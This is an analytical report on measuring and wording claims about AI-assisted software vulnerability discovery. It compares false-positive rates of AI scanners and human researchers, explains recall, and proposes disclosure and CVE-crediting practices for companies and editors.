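| Who reported | Findings | Strict measure | Broader measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people, to curl, 2019–2024 | 477 | 15% vulnerabilities | 35% vulnerabilities or bugs |
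| Anthropic's scanner, to curl, 2026 | 45 | 11% vulnerabilities | 91% vulnerabilities or bugs |
| People on HackerOne, 2015 | Not given | 23% resolved | 64% including "won't fix" and duplicates of resolved reports |
| XBOW on HackerOne, 2025, closed reports only | 583 | 22% resolved | 58% including duplicates, 94% with informative reports as well |
| Ten professionals on the university network | 71 | 97% valid | Not given |
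| Five AI configurations on the same network | 41 | 66% valid | Not given |

At curl, people did slightly better than the scanner on vulnerabilities, but much worse when ordinary bugs are also counted. About 65% of the earlier reports described no bug. Many came from people hoping for easy money, and the maintainers could usually dismiss the worst ones within minutes. Human researchers also tended to overstate severity, as does Mythos.

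XBOW's 22% is close to HackerOne's 23%, but the figures are ten years apart and come from different programmes. XBOW's staff had also screened its reports, and the comparison leaves out the 303 triaged reports that were still open.

The choice of human baseline matters a great deal. In 2015, the share of reports that met HackerOne's broader measure was 53% in public programmes and 85% in programmes open only to invited researchers. GitHub, Facebook and Google reported rates of 4%, 5% and 7% for their own programmes at the time. An AI system with a rate of 60% would be above the rate for public programmes but well below the rate for invited researchers.

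Lin and colleagues' study is the fairest comparison, because everyone searched the same network and the professionals received a flat fee of $2,000, so they had no reason to submit doubtful reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. Only 82% of the 11 findings from the best AI configuration, a version of ARTEMIS, were valid. It still came second overall, ahead of seven professionals with perfect records, because the scoring rewarded severe and technically complex findings. On this evidence, the professionals made fewer mistakes, but most did not perform better overall. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

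The number of confirmed vulnerabilities can change even if the rejection rate does not. In April 2026, when almost every report to curl involved AI, 15 to 16% of reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. But according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, compared with 73 from the bounty's first five and a half years, or roughly seven times as many per month. More people may have been searching, so the increase may not be due entirely to the models.

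A purely human baseline is also becoming hard to find. By autumn 2026, every one of the hundreds of recent reports to curl involved AI to some extent. Many submissions now come from a person working with a model, and even an expert can have a low confirmation rate. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 describes a Trail of Bits engineer who spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The work produced 22 issues, and curl was treating one of them (5%) as a confirmed vulnerability at that point. That is a third of the rate for the old bounty, although the engineer was surely more skilled than the many people who took part in it for the money. However, the list included issues of varying severity, and the figure was an early one.

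### Cloudflare's comparison with human testers

In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic also wrote that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

Neither company published error rates for Mythos or the testers, and Cloudflare's post, from four days before Anthropic's update, doesn't mention the comparison. Mythos could have beaten the testers with an error rate of 40% if they were wrong half the time, but would have needed a rate below 5% if they were wrong 5% of the time.

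Anthropic also doesn't say who the testers were, whether they examined the same code, or at what stage Cloudflare judged the model's findings. The stage matters because Cloudflare deliberately tunes its system to over-report, then uses other agents to remove bad findings. In the same post, it writes that models don't state how confident they are, as a good human researcher would. The favourable comparison therefore probably concerns findings that had already passed several checks.

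Cloudflare's engineers know their own code and have presumably dealt with findings from both people and models, so their opinion deserves some weight. But an opinion can't establish how large the difference was or whether other companies would see one.

### Flaws missed, serious flaws and human help

Precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, shows nothing about the flaws a system missed. For that one needs *recall*, the share of all the real flaws in the code that the system found. With *TP* for real flaws it reported and *FN* for real flaws it missed,

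recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

Suppose a program contains 100 vulnerabilities. One system reports ten, all real, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Another reports 160, of which 80 are real, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 80%. Reviewers would reject none of the first system's reports and half of the second's, but the second system found eight times as many vulnerabilities.

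Some tests measure how many flaws a model finds but not how many false alarms it raises. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reports that the best agent detected 47.5% of the known flaws in its main set, but the test does not penalise false alarms. In *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), models examined only functions known to be vulnerable, so they could not raise false alarms and their precision was 100% by design.

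Nobody knows what share of the flaws in real software a search finds, but later discoveries can show that it missed many. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Two releases are unlikely to have added most of those flaws, so the earlier search probably missed many of them, even if it raised few false alarms. curl's team accepted one finding from the Mythos scan in May and had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year by November. Some of the 81 were known before the scan and others may be in newer code, but Mythos probably missed some of the rest.

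Repeated runs can also reveal missed flaws. Tenable saw the number of findings and their severity ratings vary by up to 30% between identical runs of Mythos. But according to the HackerOne article in Infosecurity Magazine, if everyone relies on the same few models, they will share the same blind spots, and more runs may not help.

People also miss flaws. In *Less is More* (2022), about 150 developers reviewed code that contained two vulnerabilities. Only 37% found one and 53% found the other. Developers told to look for security problems were eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Human reviewers can therefore also miss errors in a candidate finding or reject a real one.

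The rejection rate weights every finding equally. curl's high-severity vulnerability counts as one accepted report, as does each of the five minor ones in the batch of 45. One professional in Lin and colleagues' study had 13 valid findings but scored lower than ARTEMIS, which had nine.

The rejection rate also leaves out help that people gave before the system produced its findings. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* cites an experiment in which hints from people raised agents' exploit scores from 62.5% to 95.8%. A company that gives its system such hints may see fewer rejections without the system becoming more autonomous.

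### What each published figure supports

| Published figure | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW: 49% of decided reports accepted | Recipients accepted about half of what the system and its reviewers submitted together | How many candidates the reviewers discarded |
| GitHub Security Lab: 79% of checked candidates discarded | Reviewers dropped most of what they checked | How often the system was wrong, since most of the dropped candidates were minor rather than false |
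| Anthropic: 94.2% of reviewed findings real | Outside firms rejected few of the candidates they saw | The quality of the unreviewed candidates, and how many findings were new and worth fixing |
| curl: 11% of the scanner's 45 reports accepted as vulnerabilities | The model labelled too many bugs as vulnerabilities | Whether the scanner can find serious flaws, which it did in September |
| Heelan: about one good report to 50 bad ones | o3 could find a new flaw, but someone had to do a lot of sorting | The performance of current systems with tools |
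| Liu, on Cisco: under 3% false positives | Experts and a model together can make few mistakes | How the model would do without the experts |
| Cloudflare: fewer false positives than human testers | Engineers who used Mythos had a good opinion of it | The size of the difference, and who the testers were |
| Lin and colleagues: 97% of people's findings valid, 66% of the agents' | Professionals made fewer mistakes than 2025 agents on one network | Whether this still holds for newer models |
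| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*: 47.5% of known flaws detected | The best agent missed more than half of the flaws in that test | How many false alarms it raised |

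## Wording the claim so that it is accurate

An accurate claim about AI and vulnerability discovery can fit into two or three sentences, but the writer first has to find out whether AI or a person did each step, how many findings people checked and rejected, and which of these facts the company has not published.

### A procedure for writers and editors

1. *Pick one batch of findings and one date.* Verdicts and fixes keep arriving for months, so counts from different days don't add up.
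2. *Attach "autonomous" to a named step.* Evidence can support or refute the claim that a system searched the code autonomously. "An autonomous security researcher" could mean almost anything.
3. *State who chose the targets, who screened the candidates and who wrote the reports.* If people and software shared a task, say what each contributed.
4. *Give seven counts.* Three describe the submitter's side: the candidates, the ones people reviewed and the ones they rejected. The other four are the reports submitted, accepted, closed as duplicates and fixed.
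5. *Explain how reviewers selected what they read, and why they rejected findings.* They may have read everything, drawn a random sample or started with the most serious candidates.
6. *Give the reviewers' hours.* A rough estimate is much better than nothing.
7. *List what is undisclosed.* An editor who can't find out how many candidates the reviewers rejected should write that the company has not published the number. Otherwise readers may assume that there were none.

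Suppose that the system from the earlier example, which output 1,000 candidates, had searched invoicing programs. Its owners could write:

> By 1 March our system had searched, without human help, 40 invoicing programs that our staff chose. It output 1,000 candidate flaws. Our staff spent about 150 hours checking the 200 it ranked highest, rejecting 20 as false and writing reports on the other 180. Recipients have accepted 120 reports and fixed 70 of those flaws. Of the other reports, 18 were duplicates, 12 were invalid and 30 await a verdict. Nobody has checked the remaining 800 candidates.

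An editor can check that the accepted, duplicate, invalid and undecided reports add up to 180, and that adding the 20 rejected candidates gives 200.

AISLE, the company that reported an OpenSSL flaw before Anthropic did, lists 231 CVE numbers on its website under "Autonomously discovered vulnerabilities". *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) gives AISLE's fuller description of its work (a zero-day is a flaw that the developers did not know about). According to it, people choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but do not search for the flaws themselves. For high-profile targets, they also review the fixes and disclosures by hand, "although this only rarely changes anything".

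If the long version is true, the heading is accurate, because "autonomously" describes only the discovery. The long version is still far more useful, and AISLE could improve it by replacing "rarely" with a count, since one report in 100 and one in ten might both seem rare to a reviewer.

### Five phrases that are not interchangeable

| Phrase | Condition that must hold |
|---|---|
| Found by AI | The system flagged this particular flaw before any person pointed to it, and someone has since shown that it is real |
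| Found and reproduced by AI | The system also triggered the flaw in a test on the original program, without a person repairing the test |
| Found by AI and confirmed by people | A person who was free to reject the finding examined the evidence and judged the flaw to be a vulnerability |
| Reported by AI | The system wrote the report, and it reached the recipient without anyone checking it first |
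| Found by people using AI | A person directed the search or worked out the flaw, with the system's help |

A flaw can still be described as "found by AI" if a person chose the target, but not if they pointed the system at a suspicious function. Heelan already knew about the first Linux flaw and steered o3 towards it, so "rediscovered with guidance" would be the right description. He learned of the second flaw from the model's output, so "found by AI" is fair.

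A claim that a vulnerability is "confirmed" must name the person or organisation that confirmed it. The five curl vulnerabilities that Mythos itself "confirmed" do not meet this condition. If a second model approved a finding, the writer can say that a second model checked it.

A vulnerability report can be "reported by AI" and still be completely wrong, even though the phrase may sound like the greatest achievement of the five. Anthropic's OSS Scanner fits the description because its findings go to maintainers without human review. XBOW's submissions to HackerOne do not fit it, regardless of their quality.

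Garrity's *The First CVE Wave* cites the discovery of a flaw in ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, as an example of people using AI. The person who found the flaw described using Claude for a first pass.

Two public sources sometimes describe the discovery of the same flaw differently. According to VulnCheck, Anthropic described a FreeBSD vulnerability, CVE-2026-4747, as identified and exploited fully autonomously by Mythos. The CVE record credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Both can be right if Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, started the run and took responsibility for the report but did not steer the search. A writer who can't establish what Carlini did should attribute the stronger claim to its source, as in "found by AI, according to Anthropic".

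### XBOW's first place, rewritten

XBOW announced that "an autonomous penetration tester has reached the top spot on the US leaderboard". A more accurate version would be:

In June 2025, XBOW's account ranked first on HackerOne in the United States. The company says that its AI system searched for flaws without human help, but that staff helped select the targets and reviewed its nearly 1,060 reports before submission. By the time of the announcement, recipients had accepted 433 reports, including 130 they had resolved, and 208 were duplicates. XBOW has not disclosed how many candidates its reviewers rejected, how long they spent reviewing or who wrote the reports.

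The revised wording attributes the rank to an account, because people and software earned the points together. It describes only the search as autonomous, and "the company says" shows that this claim rests on XBOW's word. It mentions the selection of targets and the staff review in place of "requires no human input".

The reworded claim cites the 433 accepted reports instead of stating that programme owners had confirmed every submission. It also omits the "thousands of validated vulnerabilities" that XBOW says it has reported over time. The post gives a total of nearly 1,060 submissions and does not account for the rest of those thousands.

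The rewording omits two details only to save space. XBOW could put back "for the first time in bug bounty history", which isn't about who did the work. It could also say that it did the review because of HackerOne's policy, as long as this doesn't suggest that the review had no effect.

### Big Sleep's 20 flaws, rewritten

Google's statements were fairly careful, but readers had to combine two of them to learn who did what. In one version:

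Google said in August 2025 that its AI agent Big Sleep had found and reproduced 20 vulnerabilities without human help, mostly in open-source software. A human expert checked them before Google reported them to the people responsible for the software. Google has not disclosed how many other findings the expert rejected, who chose the projects or who wrote the reports.

This version keeps "found and reproduced" because Google claimed autonomy for exactly those two steps. It corrects the press versions by stating that Google, not Big Sleep, reported the flaws, and by placing the expert's check before the report to maintainers.

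The rewrite also omits Google's word "first", which readers could misunderstand because of the earlier SQLite flaw. It needs "Google said" because the company had not published the recipients' verdicts. The last sentence keeps readers from taking 20 as the agent's entire output.

### Anthropic's candidate total, rewritten

Anthropic's dashboard states that the company has "disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities". It calls these "a subset of the total number of vulnerabilities" that its models have found, which makes the unchecked candidates sound like established flaws. A better summary would be:

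> By 2 November 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, prioritizing serious ones, and judged 6,009 to be real. That count includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may not fix. Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to maintainers, 3,225 of them without this review, and maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic has not published how many reports maintainers rejected or how many hours the reviews took.

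Anthropic's term "candidate" means every "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced before any triage, so the total includes guesses and program crashes. The rewrite refers to 5,087 "findings" instead of "vulnerabilities" because nobody had independently checked most of them before they were sent out.

The second sentence mentions that serious findings had priority and that the firms defined "real" broadly, so that nobody applies the firms' verdicts to all the candidates. The number of patches is the best available evidence of what maintainers did with the reports. The final clause identifies the missing verdicts and hours.

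A headline has room for only one of these corrections, and the most important is the word "candidate." eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* correctly uses the word for the May total. For the November figures, "Claude flags 37,966 possible flaws; experts have checked 17%" would also work.

### Credit types in CVE records

A CVE record has an optional field for crediting people, organisations or tools, and the CVE Program's record format defines nine types of credit. The four below are the most useful for showing how people and AI divided the work. In the example, an AI system flags the missing ownership check, Maria confirms it, and her colleague Tom reports it.

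| Type | Role | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Identifies the vulnerability | The AI system, Maria or their company |
| Reporter | Notifies those responsible | Tom |
| Analyst | Validates the vulnerability or its severity | Maria |
| Tool | Helps to discover or identify the vulnerability | The AI system |

The other types cover coordination, repair and sponsorship. A company that fills in the field carefully can record human screening for each published flaw. But the definition of "finder" leaves unclear whether the AI system or the person who ran it should get that credit, so two companies with identical workflows can make different choices. Stating the type is also optional, and the record has no place for the candidates Maria rejected.

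Many vulnerability records credit no one. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, examined all 4,889 records published in a two-week period and found credits in 46.9%. None of the 570 records from GitHub, the 438 from Microsoft or the 416 from Linux had any.

A CVE record may omit a credit that was given elsewhere. For 238 of GitHub's records, the linked advisory publicly credited someone, but GitHub had not copied the name over. Credits can also be lost later. Syed traced 43 credited records into the US government's National Vulnerability Database, and none of the copies kept the credits. It is therefore worth reading the original advisory before concluding that no person or AI system received credit.

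Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a Linux kernel developer, replied to Syed that organisations may leave the field empty as long as the CVE Program doesn't require it. He said many do so partly because of "the amount of squabbling that ensues". Having to decide whether an AI system, its user or its developer found a flaw is unlikely to reduce these disputes.

### The 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI

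Any count of vulnerabilities found by AI depends on the criteria for including them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 1,061 vulnerabilities "attributed to AI-assisted discovery". He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. His report does not give the Berkeley list's criteria or state that all 1,061 date from the first half of 2026.

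For an earlier VulnCheck analysis in April 2026, Garrity searched all CVE records for the word "Anthropic" and published the credit line of each relevant one. Applying different counting rules to his results gives very different totals.

| Rule | Records that qualify |
|---|---|
| The record contains the word "Anthropic" | 75 |
| The credit names Anthropic or researchers affiliated with it | 40 |
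| The credit also names Claude | 38 |
| Anthropic explicitly links the flaw to Project Glasswing | 1 |
| The credit names an AI system and no person or organisation | 0 |

The first rule is too broad, because the other 35 records describe flaws in Anthropic's own tools and in software that connects to them. The second includes an OpenSSL flaw whose credit lists two researchers from AISLE and one from Anthropic, but no AI system. The last rule would make it seem that AI had found nothing by itself, but 28 of the 40 records concern Firefox and credit seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic", and that wording doesn't show how much of the search Claude did alone.

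A search of credit lines also misses every record without credits. In the two weeks Syed covered, GitHub, Microsoft and Linux alone published 1,424 such records, or 29% of the total.

The broadest possible rule would count any flaw that a person found with some help from AI. Garrity's figures imply that about 35,000 CVE records appeared in the first half of 2026, roughly 11,000 more than in the previous six months. Even if all 1,061 vulnerabilities belong to that half-year, they make up 3% of the records and about a tenth of the increase.

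It would be wrong to conclude that AI found 3% of the vulnerabilities. Unrecorded use of AI may explain much of the remaining increase or very little of it, and Garrity warns against attributing all of the growth to AI. At curl, where every recent report involved AI to some extent, a broad definition of "AI-assisted" would cover nearly all newly reported vulnerabilities.

The rule also affects conclusions drawn from the list. Criminals had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, which Garrity finds close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. If the list omitted another 1,000 AI-assisted discoveries that nobody had exploited, the rate with those included would be 0.7%. His comparison is useful for the flaws on the two lists, but it can't establish the rate for all flaws found with AI.

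An accurate sentence is "VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities that two public lists attribute to AI-assisted discovery." That count does not support the claim "AI autonomously found 1,061 vulnerabilities."

### What open-source projects ask reporters to declare

Some projects ask reporters whether they used AI. In May 2025, Stenberg announced that everyone reporting a flaw in curl through HackerOne would have to answer the question "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anyone who answered yes could expect follow-up questions. Curl's policy also required reporters to make sure that everything in a report was accurate before submitting it, according to Open Source Security's *Curl vs AI with Daniel Stenberg* (2025).

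The question about AI use helped curl decide which reporters to examine more closely, but a yes would not show how people and AI had divided the work. Someone who found a flaw by hand and used a model to improve her English would have to answer yes, and so would someone who submitted a model's output unread. Now that all of curl's reports involve AI, nearly everyone would answer yes. A project could learn more by asking who first identified the flaw, who reproduced it and who wrote the report.

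The rules in the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* focus on the quality of reports. If AI helped find a bug, the reporter must treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. Reporters should test the AI system's demonstration of the bug and its proposed fix, and must be available to answer questions. The kernel developers may abandon a report if the reporter can't discuss it.

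These rules make it hard to send unchecked output successfully, but they do not expressly require reporters to disclose their use of AI. Whether a report is public or private therefore does not establish whether AI or a person found the bug.

Other policies apply mainly to code. OpenSSL (2026) requires contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line if AI produced a non-trivial part of their contribution. If a reporter submits an AI-generated fix that OpenSSL adopts, the line records who wrote the fix but not who found the flaw. NLnet Labs' *LLM Policy* (2026) bans AI-generated code and documentation but lets people include an AI-suggested fix in a vulnerability report, because the fix can help locate the problem.

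### Two attempts at a common standard

In June 2026, GCVE, a vulnerability numbering system separate from the CVE Program, published a format for recording AI use and human review. *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) lets the publisher of a vulnerability record label the AI's involvement as none, assisted, augmented or generated. A second label states whether people reviewed the AI's output fully, partially or not at all. The publisher can also name the model.

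The format describes how the record was produced, not how the flaw was found. If Maria discovers the missing ownership check by hand and a model drafts the record, the label could be "generated", while it could be "none" if an AI system discovers the flaw and Maria writes the record. The labels are therefore unsuitable for counting autonomous discoveries. Separate labels for the search, the screening and the report, each with the same three levels of human review, would be a simple way to record who did what.

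The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets large AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover, for an initial six months. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, have people validate the findings and check for duplicates. They must also contact the supplier first and let it choose another organisation to assign the number. OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority under the pilot, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* (2026).

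If the companies follow these rules, a person will have validated every flaw they assign a number to under the pilot. This makes the number better evidence than a raw candidate, although the validator may work for the company that wants the credit. The rules do not require the companies to publish how long the validators worked or how many candidates they rejected.

### Objections to publishing the counts

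Total counts reveal little about how a system works, so a company can publish them with little risk to its trade secrets. Anthropic publishes the numbers of candidates and reviews without publishing its prompts, and it uses hashes to commit to individual findings without describing them. Detailed breakdowns are riskier because a competitor could learn which kinds of flaw a system handles badly. If all the findings come from one client, even the total could expose how insecure that client's software is. In that case, the company can combine several clients' results or wait until the client has repaired the flaws.

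Even a small team with little time can probably keep records of its reviews. Someone who spends 45 minutes checking a candidate can note the verdict and the reason in 30 seconds, which adds about 1% to the work. Hours are harder to track, so the team could time a sample and estimate the rest. Someone reporting a single flaw needs no statistics and can write, "Claude flagged this flaw; I reproduced it and wrote the report."

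The objection that readers will make unfair comparisons is harder to answer. GitHub Security Lab's 79% discard rate looks much worse than the 6% for Anthropic's outside firms, although the lab mostly dropped minor flaws rather than false positives. A company that publishes nothing avoids such comparisons, so one that honestly reports its figures can be at a disadvantage.

Stating the reasons for rejection removes much of this problem, but results from well-maintained code still aren't comparable with results from neglected code. A company should therefore also describe its targets, and readers should not rank companies by a single percentage. Companies might also improve their rate by leaving the weakest candidates unread. Publishing the number of unread candidates would reveal this.

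The following minimum meets these objections reasonably well, because it leaves out prompts, clients' names and individual flaws:

- the date and the general kind of software searched
- who chose the targets, screened the candidates and wrote the reports
- the number of candidates left after automatic checks
- how many of these people checked, and how they selected them
- how many they rejected as false, and how many they dropped for other reasons
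- how many reports the company sent.

The verdicts, fixes and review hours can follow in a later update.
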